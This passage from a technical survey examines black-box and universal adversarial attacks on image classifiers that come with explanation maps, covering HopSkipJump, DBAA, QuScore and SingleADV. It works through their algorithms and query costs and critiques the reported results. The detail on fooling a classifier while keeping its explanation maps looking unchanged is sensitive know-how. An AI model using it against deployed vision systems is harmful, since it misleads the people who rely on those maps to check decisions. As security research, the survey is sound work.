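| (1, 0) | (0.67, 0.26) | goose | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0.62, 0.31) | goose | (0, 1) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | (0.58, 0.23) | dog | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | (0.65, 0.22) | dog | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The average of the last column is (0.3, 0.6). Scaling it to length 1 gives (0.45, 0.89), which is about 10 degrees from the true direction, (0.6, 0.8).

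In the first round, the step is as long as the current distance to the dog picture, 0.42. It leads to (0.81, 0.64), which is still a goose. A second binary search from there toward the dog stops at (0.455, 0.384), which reduces the distance to 0.31. The closest possible goose picture is 0.30 away.

### The same search on a real photograph

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values instead of two, and the direction estimate becomes much worse. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive how good an estimate of this kind is. For q probes at right angles to one another in d dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction is on average

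$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q - 1) + 1\right).$$

Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. HopSkipJump sends 100 probes in its first round, which gives an estimated direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.02. That is an angle of 89 degrees, while a direction with no information would be at about 90. Each round therefore makes only slight progress and takes many queries, because the number of probes grows with the square root of the round number and each binary search adds about 26 queries. At that rate, 20,000 queries allow roughly 40 rounds.

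The probes must also be extremely small. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate points the right way on average as δ shrinks to zero, but their error bound grows with the size of the picture unless δ shrinks in proportion. They therefore set δ to the current distance divided by d. At a distance of 72, typical for a targeted attack after 1,000 queries, this changes each pixel value by about a millionth, which is about 3,000 times less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. A service that accepts only such files would round away nearly all of the probe, so an attacker would need longer probes, for which the error bound is looser.

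The results below are for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet pictures. They give the median size of the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Queries | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, chosen label | Boundary Attack, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.329 | 0.615 |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.219 | 0.596 |
| 20,000 | 0.007 | 0.091 | 0.326 |

After 20,000 queries, the targeted attack still changes pixels by 0.091, thirteen times as much as the untargeted attack and about three times the 0.031 limit that ADV² kept to. A white-box targeted attack reached 0.01 on the same dataset. From sample pictures, Chen and colleagues judge that a good targeted picture on ImageNet takes 10,000 to 20,000 queries. Google's image service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes. But Chen and colleagues note that a service could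 treat many similar queries as fraud and block them.

Another drawback, which the distances do not measure, is the classifier's low confidence in the HopSkipJump picture. At the boundary, the target class ties with the next most likely class, so its probability can hardly exceed 0.5, far below the confidence that ADV² achieved. A system that sends low-confidence pictures to a person would probably catch this one, whatever its map looked like. The attacker could stop further inside the goose region by making a larger change, but cannot see the confidence rising.

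### How much the starting picture matters

HopSkipJump starts with a random picture from the target class. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap between the two kinds of attack to this random start, because the search can get stuck in a poor local minimum, where small changes bring no improvement even though much closer goose pictures exist elsewhere.

Starting without any picture of the target class would be worse. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *GuidedRay* for a search that moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so that only the pattern of ups and downs matters. For each of 5,000 pictures, they chose a target class at random, built the pattern that points from the picture toward a second picture, and tried it at 200 strengths. On ImageNet, with a DenseNet-121, the pattern reached the target class in 10.1% of cases when the second picture belonged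 to that class and in 0.5% when it belonged to another class. On CIFAR-10, which has only 10 classes, the rates were 38.7% and 21.5%.

Even with a good reference picture, nine in ten patterns fail on ImageNet. HopSkipJump avoids this problem because a straight line to a goose picture always ends at an image classified as a goose. GuidedRay makes many varied copies of one or more target-class pictures and screens each resulting pattern with a single query before using more queries on it. It had a higher success rate than five earlier label-only attacks at each of four budgets between 500 and 5,000 queries. Xu and colleagues improve a later stage of the search by adding momentum, so that each step also draws on the steps before it. They can also add gradients from surrogate models.

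These attacks all try to get the label with as small a change as possible, without trying to control an attribution map.

### Why the goose picture spoils the map

Unlike ADV², which starts with the right map and has to change the label, a label-only search starts from an image of the chosen class, which has the right label but the wrong map. If that image shows a goose on the right and the original image shows a dog on the left, the starting map highlights the right. As the search blends the two images, a faint goose remains on the right and probably keeps the label at "goose", so an interpreter that works properly should highlight it.

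The labels don't help the attacker move that evidence. In CAM, a class score is the sum of that class's map over all positions, so different maps can give the same score. For example, a picture might have only two positions, left and right, and an original map for "dog" of (0.9, 0.1). The search could arrive at either of two altered pictures, whose maps for "goose" are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Both have a dog score of 0.9 and a goose score of 1.0, so the classifier labels both "goose". With a threshold at half the maximum, the first map has an IoU of 0 with the original and the second has an IoU of 1. The attacker needs the second picture but can't distinguish it from the first by its label.

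Getting closer to the original dog picture helps preserve its map, since an identical picture would have the same map, but it may not help enough. Ordinary PGD disturbed the CAM map far more than ADV² did under the same pixel limit, and HopSkipJump's targeted pictures typically exceed that limit threefold even after 20,000 queries. The comparison is rough because PGD pushes pictures far past the boundary, and one that barely crosses it might disturb the map less.

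Counting a picture as a success only if it has the target label and a map close to the original would leave the binary search without a successful picture to start from. The goose picture fails on the map, the dog picture fails on the label, and there may be no success between them. If the label changes to "goose" once the goose picture makes up 40% of the blend, and the map is acceptable only below 30%, no blend passes both tests. The attacker would have to leave the straight line between the two pictures, first getting the target label and then repairing the map, or accept bad maps early on and tighten the requirement gradually. Either way, the attacker needs maps for many of the pictures along the way, and a label-only reply does not include them.

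### What is known about DBAA

Zhan and colleagues report results that suggest they overcame this difficulty. They presented DBAA in July 2022 at ICME, a multimedia conference. According to their abstract, the classifier assigns DBAA's pictures to the target class, while the interpretations remain "very similar" to those of the unaltered pictures. DBAA has the same goal as ADV² but needs far less access. They found high attack success rates and high IoU scores for every combination of classifier and interpreter they tested.

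The abstract contains no numbers. It does not specify the classifiers, the interpreters, the number of queries, the permitted pixel change or the IoU threshold. It also does not specify whether DBAA starts from a target-class picture, how the search uses the maps, or whether the maps come from the victim's interpreter or a surrogate's.

The threat from this attack depends most on where the maps come from. Zhan and colleagues' term "decision-based" describes the classifier's output, which is a label. If the victim also displayed a map with each label, the attacker would receive many numbers per query and could check directly whether the map still looked as intended, so the attack would hardly be label-only. If the maps came from a surrogate, the attacker would need no queries to get them, but a wrong guess about the victim's interpreter could undo most of the benefit, as it did in the ADV²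 tests.

The missing query count is nearly as serious, because the results of label-only searches depend strongly on the number of queries. A high success rate after 1,000 queries would be a remarkable improvement on HopSkipJump, which had to satisfy only one of the two conditions, but the same rate after 100,000 queries would be much less surprising.

Zhan and colleagues' claim to be first holds only for label-only access. They write that existing attacks on IDLSes "all focus on the white-box setting", but a conference that opened seven weeks before theirs had a black-box attack on its programme. That paper, *Black-box and Target-specific Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Juraev and colleagues, 2022), comb ​ines surrogate models with a genetic search guided by class scores. Explanations had also been used in label-only attacks before, but for a different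 purpose. *Black Box Explanation Guided Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Jing, Meng and colleagues, 2019) uses them to make the Boundary Attack's search more efficient.

Later work on the same problem does not fill the gaps. *Stealthy Query-Efficient Opaque Attack Against Interpretable Deep Learning* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) still calls black-box attacks on IDLSes "an unexplored field" and omits DBAA from its review of earlier attacks.

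## Genetic search from surrogate examples: black-box AdvEdge and QuScore

Black-box AdvEdge appeared seven weeks before DBAA and is much more fully documented. Abdukhamidov and colleagues presented it in 2022 as a version of their own white-box attack, AdvEdge. They later renamed it QuScore, for "query-efficient score-based", and described it again in two 2023 preprints and a 2025 journal article. The attacker needs a victim model that returns class probabilities and a surrogate model with its own interpreter. The attack often takes only five queries.

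### AdvEdge: changes that follow the edges

Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2021), in *AdvEdge*, kept the loss function of ADV², with its prediction term and its map term, but changed the step:

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(i)} - E(x_\circ) \otimes \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \ell_{adv}(x^{(i)})\right)\right).$$

E(x_∘) is a grid of edge weights for the unaltered picture, and ⊗ multiplies two grids position by position. The weights come from the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that measures how fast the brightness changes horizontally (d_h) and vertically (d_v) around each pixel. Each pixel's weight is the square root of d_h² + d_v².

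Suppose d_h = 0.3 and d_v = 0.4 at the outline of a dog's ear. The weight there is 0.5, so each step moves the pixel by half a brightness level, and 16 steps in the same direction take it to the limit of about 8 levels. In clear sky, where the weight might be 0.005, all 300 steps of the attack can move a pixel by at most 1.5 levels. The noise is therefore concentrated around edges. A variant, AdvEdge+, applies the full step wherever the weight is above 0.1 and doesn't change any other pixels.

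Abdukhamidov and colleagues say the changes are limited to edges inside the region the interpreter highlights, but the formula contains no such limit. In the QuScore papers, they write the weight as the intersection of the edge image and the attribution map, without defining how to intersect two grids of continuous values.

In tests on 10,000 pictures with randomly chosen target classes, AdvEdge always produced the target label, on both ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 and with all four interpreters. Its interpretation maps were closer to the originals than those of ADV², and it added less noise. In *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted*, Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to other ways of altering a picture. They found that keeping to the edges takes more noise than ADV² needs when the attack bends the picture instead of changing pixel values.

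ADV² did worse in these comparisons than in the original tests by Zhang and colleagues. With CAM on ResNet-50, the classifier's average confidence in the target class was 0.57, compared with at least 0.98 in the original tests. Abdukhamidov and colleagues attribute the difference to the data and the models. Their use of only 300 steps, far fewer than in the original tests, may also have contributed.

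### A population of five

AdvEdge needs gradients, which the attacker cannot get from the victim model, so the black-box version runs AdvEdge only on the surrogate and then improves the resulting examples with a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, repeatedly mixes and alters them, and discards the worse ones. The microbial genetic algorithm, which Inman Harvey described in 2009, is a simple version modelled on bacteria that pass genes to one another. It picks two candidates at random, compares them, and overwrites part of the worse one with part of the better one.

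*MGAAttack* (2020) had already used this algorithm with a surrogate against ordinary classifiers, without trying to preserve a map. On ImageNet, it made a VGG-19 network produce a wrong label more than 99.9% of the time, using only 16 queries.

QuScore begins with five altered pictures, the seeds, which the attacker makes by running AdvEdge on the surrogate and its interpreter. The 2022 paper then reduces each seed to a pattern of pluses and minuses. With x_j for a value in the original picture and x'_j for the same value in the seed, the change becomes

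$$\delta_j = \begin{cases} -\varepsilon & x'_j - x_j < 0 \\ +\varepsilon & x'_j - x_j \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

where ε is 8 brightness levels. The attacker sends all five pictures to the victim. If any of them gets a wrong label, the attack is over. Otherwise the search begins:

1. Pick two of the five at random. The fitness of each is −log p, where p is the probability that the victim gives the true class. The picture with the higher fitness is the winner, and the other is the loser.
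2. Build a child by taking each value from the winner with probability 0.7 and from the loser otherwise. This is the crossover.
3. Flip the sign of each value in the child with probability 0.0001. This is the mutation.
4. Send the child to the victim, and stop if its label is wrong. Otherwise put the child in the loser's place and return to step 1.

The search gives up after 50,000 queries.

### One generation with six pixels

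Take a picture of six grey pixels that the victim can label "dog" or "wolf". Write s_j for the sign of the change to pixel j, and suppose the victim computes the probability of "dog" as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = 2.2 - (0.6s_1 + 0.4s_2 + 0.5s_3 + 0.3s_4 + 0.7s_5 + 0.2s_6).$$

In the unaltered picture every s_j is 0, and p is 0.90. The attacker doesn't know the formula and sees only the probabilities. The algorithm draws two pictures from the population and combines them:

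| Picture | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Probability of "dog" | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | + | + | − | + | + | − | 0.711 | 0.34 |
| Loser | − | + | + | − | + | + | 0.786 | 0.24 |
| Child | + | + | + | + | + | − | 0.475 | 0.74 |

Here the child takes pixels 2 and 3 from the loser and the rest from the winner. Mutation would change one of six values only about once in 1,700 children, so we assume it changes none. The probability of "dog" is now below 0.5, the label becomes "wolf", and the attack stops. If pixel 3 had also come from the winner, the child would have been a copy of the winner and the attacker would have wasted a query.

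In a real picture, mutation changes a little more. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, each with a 0.0001 chance of flipping, so about 15 flip per child on average. Crossover can change far more. If the parents differ at half of all positions, the child takes the loser's value at about 22,600 of them.

However, crossover cannot change a value that is the same in all five pictures, so at those positions the search relies on the roughly 15 random flips. How much the seeds differ therefore matters a great deal, and crossover would do nothing if they were identical. None of the papers explains how AdvEdge produces five different seeds from one picture.

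### What happens to the edges

Reducing the seeds to plus and minus signs undoes most of what AdvEdge was designed to do. A pixel in clear sky that AdvEdge changed by one level now changes by eight, and a pixel it left unchanged increases by eight, so the noise covers the whole picture at full strength.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues measure noise with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for two identical pictures, and call 1 − SSIM the noise rate. On ImageNet it averages about 0.20 for the black-box attack, while the averages they plot for AdvEdge in *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted* are no higher than 0.14. They describe the black-box pictures as imperceptibly different from the originals but report no test with human viewers.

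*Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023), the longer of the two preprints, omits the conversion rule and lists noise limited to edges as a condition of the attack. But the conversion probably remained, because the paper also requires each change to be exactly +ε or −ε and reports the same noise rates as in 2022.

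It also weakens the attacker's control over the map, because AdvEdge optimises the map of the picture it produces and the victim receives a different picture.

### Five queries for some pictures, hundreds for others

The main tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, that the classifier labelled correctly with confidence above 60%. The table gives the results for CAM, then Grad. The last column is the average confidence in the attacked pictures' labels.

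| Surrogate | Victim | Success rate | Average queries | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Inception-V3 | 95%, 95% | 438, 480 | 0.46, 0.45 |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-169 | 99%, 100% | 210, 232 | 0.52, 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 100%, 100% | 180, 180 | 0.41, 0.42 |
| DenseNet-169 | Inception-V3 | 95%, 95% | 363, 372 | 0.42, 0.43 |
| DenseNet-169 | ResNet-50 | 100%, 100% | 189, 189 | 0.55, 0.54 |
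| DenseNet-169 | VGG-19 | 100%, 100% | 158, 161 | 0.44, 0.43 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of much smaller images, the attack had a 100% success rate for every pair of models and took 53 to 170 queries on average.

The median was 5 queries in every case. Sending the five seeds already takes 5 queries, so in at least half of the successful attacks, one of the seeds from the surrogate worked on the victim without any genetic search. The other pictures took many more queries. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception-V3 as the victim and CAM as the interpreter, the average was 438 and the median was 5, so the half that needed more queries averaged at least 871.

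These averages must also leave out the failures. If the 5% of pictures that failed against Inception-V3 had each used the full 50,000 queries, they alone would have raised the average to about 2,500. An attacker who continued each search until it succeeded or reached the limit would use about 2,900 queries per picture.

Stopping the search early lowers the attack's success rate only slightly. Abdukhamidov and colleagues later tested the attack with both surrogates and a limit of 500 queries. It still had a success rate of 94% against Inception-V3, with an average of 48 queries, and 93% against VGG-19. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from the seeds and a short search.

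The query counts exclude computation on the surrogate, which the victim cannot observe. Generating one AdvEdge image took about 16 seconds with CAM on ResNet-50 and 33 seconds with Grad.

The 2022 paper also includes four rows in which the surrogate and the victim have the same architecture. All four have a 100% success rate, and the average is 5.00 queries in three of them and 8.66 in the fourth, ResNet-50 with Grad. If the surrogate and the victim were the same trained network, which seems likely, the attack in these rows is close to a white-box attack. The 8.66 average would then mean that for some pictures all five seeds failed on the network they came from, although AdvEdge itself had a 100% success rate on it. The conversion to pluses and minuses could explain this. The 2023 preprint drops the four rows to make the black-box setting realistic.

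The classifier's low confidence in the attacked pictures is a practical weakness. Every test picture had a confidence above 60% before the attack, but the average afterwards was at most 55% on ImageNet. A 60% cutoff would reject an attacked picture of average confidence without rejecting any of the originals. The search stops as soon as the label changes. Abdukhamidov and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and suggest changing the objective to reward confidence in the wrong class.

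### Any wrong label will do

Neither "Target-specific", in the title of the 2022 paper, nor "Single-class Attack", one of its keywords, describes the algorithm. The search stops at any label other than the true one, and the fitness function rewards only a fall in the probability of the true class. The attacker doesn't choose which wrong label the classifier gives, and the attack doesn't single out one class of pictures. It is targeted in only one of the three senses, which is that it aims for a chosen map.

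White-box AdvEdge aimed at a particular class. In the extended paper, Abdukhamidov and colleagues loosely call the attack "non-targeted", but they explain that it forces the classifier to return a specific, randomly selected class. The success condition of the black-box version no longer requires a specific class.

QuScore's query counts are hard to compare with those of targeted attacks because, on ImageNet, any of 999 labels counts as success for QuScore, while a targeted attack has to reach one. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, so QuScore can succeed by turning one terrier into another, a mistake that would rarely matter. The algorithm is easy to adapt to a target class such as "goose". The attacker would reward the probability of "goose" and stop only when the classifier predicts it. But many of the seeds that now work immediately would fail, and there are no published results for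 such a version.

### Where the similar maps come from

Abdukhamidov and colleagues measured map similarity by averaging the IoU over nine thresholds, so the score doesn't depend on a single threshold. With Grad, the median score was above 0.9 on all three datasets. With CAM, it was above 0.9 for the victim models ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 but less stable for VGG-19 and Inception-V3. The researchers summarise the results as medians above 0.8.

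The genetic search does not produce this similarity. In the 2023 preprint, the attacker has no access to the victim's interpreter, and the fitness function uses only class probabilities. A child with the wrong label counts as a success even if its map has changed greatly. Any similarity must therefore come from the seeds, which AdvEdge optimised against the surrogate's interpreter.

Only the AdvEdge stage optimises the label and the interpretation simultaneously, although Abdukhamidov and colleagues describe QuScore as doing so in their 2025 article. They also argue that pairing a fitter picture with a less fit one helps keep the noise in the regions that matter to the interpreter, but the pair is chosen at random and ranked without information about any interpretation map. They present this pairing as part of a modified microbial algorithm, though the algorithm normally works this way.

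There is some evidence that the seeds do help. Abdukhamidov and colleagues compared QuScore with BASES, an attack that relies on an ensemble of surrogate models and ignores the map. Both attacks had the same two surrogates and a limit of 500 queries:

| Victim | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | QuScore | 94% | 48.0 | 0.89 |
| Inception-V3 | BASES | 89% | 2.8 | 0.33 |
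| VGG-19 | QuScore | 93% | 25.6 | 0.84 |
| VGG-19 | BASES | 91% | 2.1 | 0.35 |

BASES is much cheaper, and with 20 surrogates its success rate rises to 99% and 100%. But its maps are far from the originals.

They also compared QuScore with an older method, the Hybrid Attack, which had low IoU scores too. That comparison is less informative because the Hybrid Attack's noise rate on ImageNet was 0.64, more than three times QuScore's, and altering an image that heavily may well change its map.

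A cleaner test would run the same genetic search from seeds made by ordinary PGD, with the same limit on pixel changes. Any difference in IoU would then come from AdvEdge. Part of the similarity between the maps could have simpler causes. The attacked pictures barely cross the decision boundary, and if the new label is a closely related class, such as another breed of dog, its map should highlight the same animal anyway. This can't be the whole explanation if BASES, which also accepts any wrong label, disturbs the maps much more.

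The high scores for Grad are also surprising. In the ADV² tests, Grad had the lowest IoU of the four interpreters, even though that attacker had full access. Abdukhamidov and colleagues call Grad difficult to deceive but report their best scores on it. Their only explanation is that the attack is effective.

All these scores come from tests in which the attacker guessed the interpreter correctly, so the surrogate and the victim both used CAM or both used Grad. A correct guess mattered a great deal for ADV². In *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted*, Abdukhamidov and colleagues report that AdvEdge's maps carry over to other interpreters in most cases, and better than those of ADV². But they made those adversarial images with white-box access to the classifier. The QuScore experiments don't test an unknown classifier together with a wrongly guessed interpreter.

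### Transfer to a third model

Once a picture has fooled one victim, the attacker can try it on another model without further search. Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested this on all three datasets. The new model gave a wrong label 69% of the time on average, and the average IoU was 0.90. The wrong-label rate fell to 48% on CIFAR-10 when pictures made on DenseNet-169 to attack ResNet-50 were sent to Inception-V3, and it reached 85% in other combinations.

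Pictures made against a victim that was harder to fool transferred better. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate and CAM as the interpreter, ImageNet pictures that had fooled Inception-V3 also fooled ResNet-50 in 74% of cases and VGG-19 in 81%. Pictures that had fooled VGG-19 also fooled ResNet-50 in 69% of cases and Inception-V3 in 62%. One likely reason is that attacking Inception-V3 selects for stronger pictures, whereas almost any seed may be good enough to fool VGG-19.

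Here too, any wrong label counts as success, and the third model does not have to make the same mistake as the victim. A 69% chance of success without any queries is useful to an attacker who only wants to avoid the correct label, but it is very weak evidence of how often an attack would produce the label "goose".

### What changed between 2022 and 2025

All 12 ImageNet averages for different architectures in the 2022 paper reappear in the 2023 preprint, identical to two decimal places, and again in the 2025 article. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, the shorter preprint by Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023), repeats two of them, for CAM with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. The four publications therefore report one set of main experiments, with additions, rather than four independent confirmations.

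The 2025 article uses "opaque" instead of "black-box" and calls the winner and loser "alpha" and "omega", but the fitness function and stopping rule are unchanged. Abdukhamidov and colleagues now specify that the attacker receives class probabilities and that the IoU scores include only successful attacks. They also published their code. Besides the comparisons with BASES and the Hybrid Attack, they added tests against adversarially trained models, where the attack's success rate fell to between 37% and 46% in one set of experiments.

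Another new test lowered the limit on pixel changes from 8/255, but the paper gives the new limit as 4/255 in the text and 2/255 in the heading of the results table. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-V3 as the victim, the success rate was again 95%, with an average of 633 queries and an IoU of 0.82.

Some of the new query counts cannot be right as printed. For two robust models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, the article reports a limit of 1,000 queries, a median of 5, and averages of 685 and 566. A median of 5 means that at least half of the attacks took 5 or fewer queries, so with a limit of 1,000 the average could not exceed 502.5. Counting failures in the average but not in the median would raise the maximum to about 627 for the first model and 537 for the second, both still below the reported averages.

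## One pattern that turns one class into another: SingleADV

SingleADV uses one pattern, computed in advance, that is meant to make the classifier label any dog a "goose", for example, without changing the explanation maps or the labels of other classes. It is more target-specific than black-box AdvEdge, from the same research group, which had "target-specific" in its title but accepted any wrong label and needed a new attack for every picture.

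Abdukhamidov and colleagues posted the attack as a preprint in 2023. The journal version, *SingleADV*, by Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in May 2024. It adds settings missing from the preprint and revises a comparison with an earlier attack, but the average results are the same.

### Patterns that spare the other classes

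The first universal perturbations affected pictures of every class. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) attributes the next step to concern about detection, since an observer would soon suspect a system that gets everything wrong. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) therefore computed a pattern that makes a network misclassify only pictures from a chosen group of classes, without controlling which wrong label it assigns.

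In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also chose the wrong label in advance. In their example, a pattern makes a car's classifier classify "right turn" signs as "left turn" without changing how it classifies other signs. Such a pattern suits live video because the attacker prepares it beforehand and only has to add it to each frame.

Benz and colleagues explain that the two aims conflict because a pattern that pushes one class toward a chosen label tends to push other classes the same way. Their algorithm limits this by training on pictures from both the source class and other classes, and by ignoring further gains on a source picture once it is firmly in the chosen class. On two ImageNet classifiers, its patterns still moved about 73% of source pictures into the chosen class, along with 14% to 17% of pictures from other classes.

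SingleADV descends directly from *Label Universal Targeted Attack* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2019), which used nearly the same algorithm without the map term. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) extended that work. With pixel changes of up to 15 brightness levels, the attack made four ImageNet classifiers assign 71% to 86% of source pictures to the chosen class. The classifiers also assigned 24% to 37% of other pictures to that class, which Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues call leakage.

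Akhtar and colleagues also ran their algorithm without the part that protects other classes. Leakage rose by between 18.5% and 63.6%, depending on the classifier, but the success rate on the source class changed little, by 5.2% at most.

On a face recognition model, leakage was only 1.9%. Akhtar and colleagues suspect this is because a face fills most of the picture, so the pattern depends less on backgrounds that many classes share. They also printed altered ImageNet pictures on plain paper and held them up to a laptop webcam, and a VGG-16 classifier often returned the chosen wrong label. For this test, they picked pictures on which the pattern was relatively easy to see.

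### Four constraints

SingleADV adds the attribution map to this scheme. Write p for the pattern, c_t for the target class, x for a picture of the source class and x̂ for a picture of any other class. Abdukhamidov and colleagues set four constraints:

1. The altered picture gets the target label: f(x + p) = c_t.
2. The pictures to be relabelled come only from the source class.
3. Pictures of other classes rarely get the target label. The probability that f(x̂ + p) = c_t must be below γ.
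4. The map stays as it was: g(x + p; f) ≈ g(x; f).

No value in the pattern may exceed a limit η. In the journal version, η is 7 brightness levels on the usual 0-to-255 scale, or 0.027 on the 0-to-1 scale. ADV² allowed slightly more, 0.031, and could compute a different change for each picture.

A single pattern cannot relabel every dog, so the attacker aims for a success rate of at least γ, which the journal version sets at 0.7. The third constraint uses the same γ. Read literally, it would allow the classifier to label 69% of all tractors "goose", and it places no limit on other wrong labels for tractors, such as "plough". Any real protection for the other classes therefore has to come from the algorithm.

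### From a batch of pictures to a pattern

The algorithm starts with an empty pattern and improves it in small steps. At each step it draws a batch of pictures, half from the source class and half from other classes. It computes the map of each unaltered picture, subtracts the current pattern from the picture, and clips the result to the valid range of pixel values. (The constraints add the pattern and the algorithm subtracts it, which only reverses its sign.)

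Each altered picture then gets a loss with two terms, as in ADV². For source pictures and other pictures respectively, the losses are

$$L(x) = \ell_{prd}(f(x), c_t) + \lambda\, \ell_{int}(g(x; f), m_x),$$

$$L(\hat{x}) = \ell_{prd}(f(\hat{x}), c_{\hat{x}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{int}(g(\hat{x}; f), m_{\hat{x}}).$$

Here x and x̂ are the altered pictures, m_x and m_x̂ are the maps of the original pictures, and c_x̂ is the correct class of x̂. The loss for a dog falls as the classifier moves toward "goose", and the loss for a tractor falls as the classifier's confidence in "tractor" rises. Both losses penalise changes to the map. The weight λ is 0.02 for Grad, 0.65 for CAM and 400 for MASK. The preprint's listing has one target map for the whole batch, which could not match every picture. The journal version compares each picture with its own map.

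Next, the algorithm combines the gradients from the two halves of the batch:

$$\psi = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}[\nabla L(x)] + \vartheta\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla L(\hat{x})]\right), \qquad \vartheta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(x)\|_2}{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(\hat{x})\|_2}.$$

The factor ϑ is needed because the tractor, which the classifier already labels correctly, has a small loss and gradient, while a dog that must become a goose has large ones. Without scaling, the gradients from the dog images would almost entirely determine the pattern.

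Suppose a batch holds two-pixel images of a dog and a tractor. The dog's gradient is (0.6, 0.8), of length 1, and the tractor's is (−0.06, 0.08), of length 0.1. Their plain average is (0.27, 0.44), which would change the first pixel in the wrong direction for the tractor. With ϑ = 10, the average becomes (0, 0.8). The first pixel, where the gradients have opposite signs, stays the same, and the second, where they have the same sign, changes.

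Because each batch is a small random sample, its gradient is noisy. The algorithm therefore keeps two running averages for every pixel value, one of the gradient and one of its square. These are the first and second moments, and the method comes from Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks:

$$v_i = 0.9\, v_{i-1} + 0.1\, \psi_i, \qquad \omega_i = 0.999\, \omega_{i-1} + 0.001\, \psi_i^2,$$

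$$\bar{p} = \frac{v_i / (1 - 0.9^i)}{\sqrt{\omega_i / (1 - 0.999^i)}}.$$

Both averages start at zero, so they are much too small at first. After one step, v holds only a tenth of the gradient. Dividing by 1 − 0.9^i and 1 − 0.999^i corrects for this. Akhtar and colleagues derive these divisors by writing the running average out as a sum.

After the first two batches, a pixel's entry in p̄ is 1 if its gradient was 1 in both, but about −0.05 if its gradient was 1 and then −1. The pattern therefore changes mostly where successive batches push it in the same direction. The moments only smooth the gradient, and it is the second half of each batch that protects the other classes, although Abdukhamidov and colleagues describe the moments as a check that those classes don't cross their decision boundaries.

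Finally, the algorithm divides p̄ by its largest entry, so that the largest change is exactly one brightness level. It adds the result to the pattern and clips every value to between −7 and 7.

The loop stops when the fooling ratio reaches γ in the preprint, and when the classifier's confidence in the target class reaches γ in the journal version. Neither rule takes leakage or the maps into account, so the final pattern could do badly on both.

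### Panda to cat, dog to goose, cup to wolf

Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested SingleADV with full access on four ImageNet classifiers and three interpreters, leaving out RTS. They chose three pairs of classes at random and computed each pattern from training pictures (ImageNet has about 1,300 per class). They then applied it to test pictures that had not been used to train the classifier or compute the pattern. The table gives fooling ratios averaged over the three pairs.

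| Classifier | CAM | Grad | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

SingleADV's average success rate is 0.74, with 0.79 for panda to cat, 0.75 for dog to goose and 0.69 for cup to wolf. Its ready-made pattern is more convenient for the attacker than ADV², which reached nearly 100%, but it fails on about a quarter of the pictures.

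When SingleADV succeeded, the classifier's average confidence in the wrong label was 78%. This is far higher than in the QuScore tests, where a 60% cutoff would have rejected the average attacked picture. Most successful SingleADV pictures would probably pass that cutoff.

ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so a fooling ratio measured on all the pictures in one class must be an even percentage. Every ratio that Akhtar and colleagues report for ImageNet is even, but the SingleADV results include 85%, 87% and 71%. Perhaps Abdukhamidov and colleagues averaged several runs or discarded some test pictures. "Dog" may also cover several classes, because ImageNet divides dogs by breed and has no general dog class. If "dog" means a single breed, all the other breeds are among the classes that the pattern should not affect.

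With two of the three interpreters, CAM and Grad, the maps stayed similar to the originals. The average IoU, taken over nine thresholds as in the QuScore tests, was above 0.6 on all four classifiers. The attack by Akhtar and colleagues, which ignores the map, scored below 0.3. The map term therefore seems to preserve the maps, even with a single pattern for a whole class.

With MASK, the scores were much lower. Abdukhamidov and colleagues point out that MASK finds its map by a search, and that even slight noise can change the result. They looked through many of the maps, without asking anyone else to compare them, and judged that the highlighted regions were still in roughly the right place, though different in shape and size.

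### Does 33% leakage fit a single-class attack?

Abdukhamidov and colleagues report an average leakage rate of 33%. They call this a limited impact on other classes, but taken at face value, it means the classifier mislabels one in three pictures the attack was not meant to affect.

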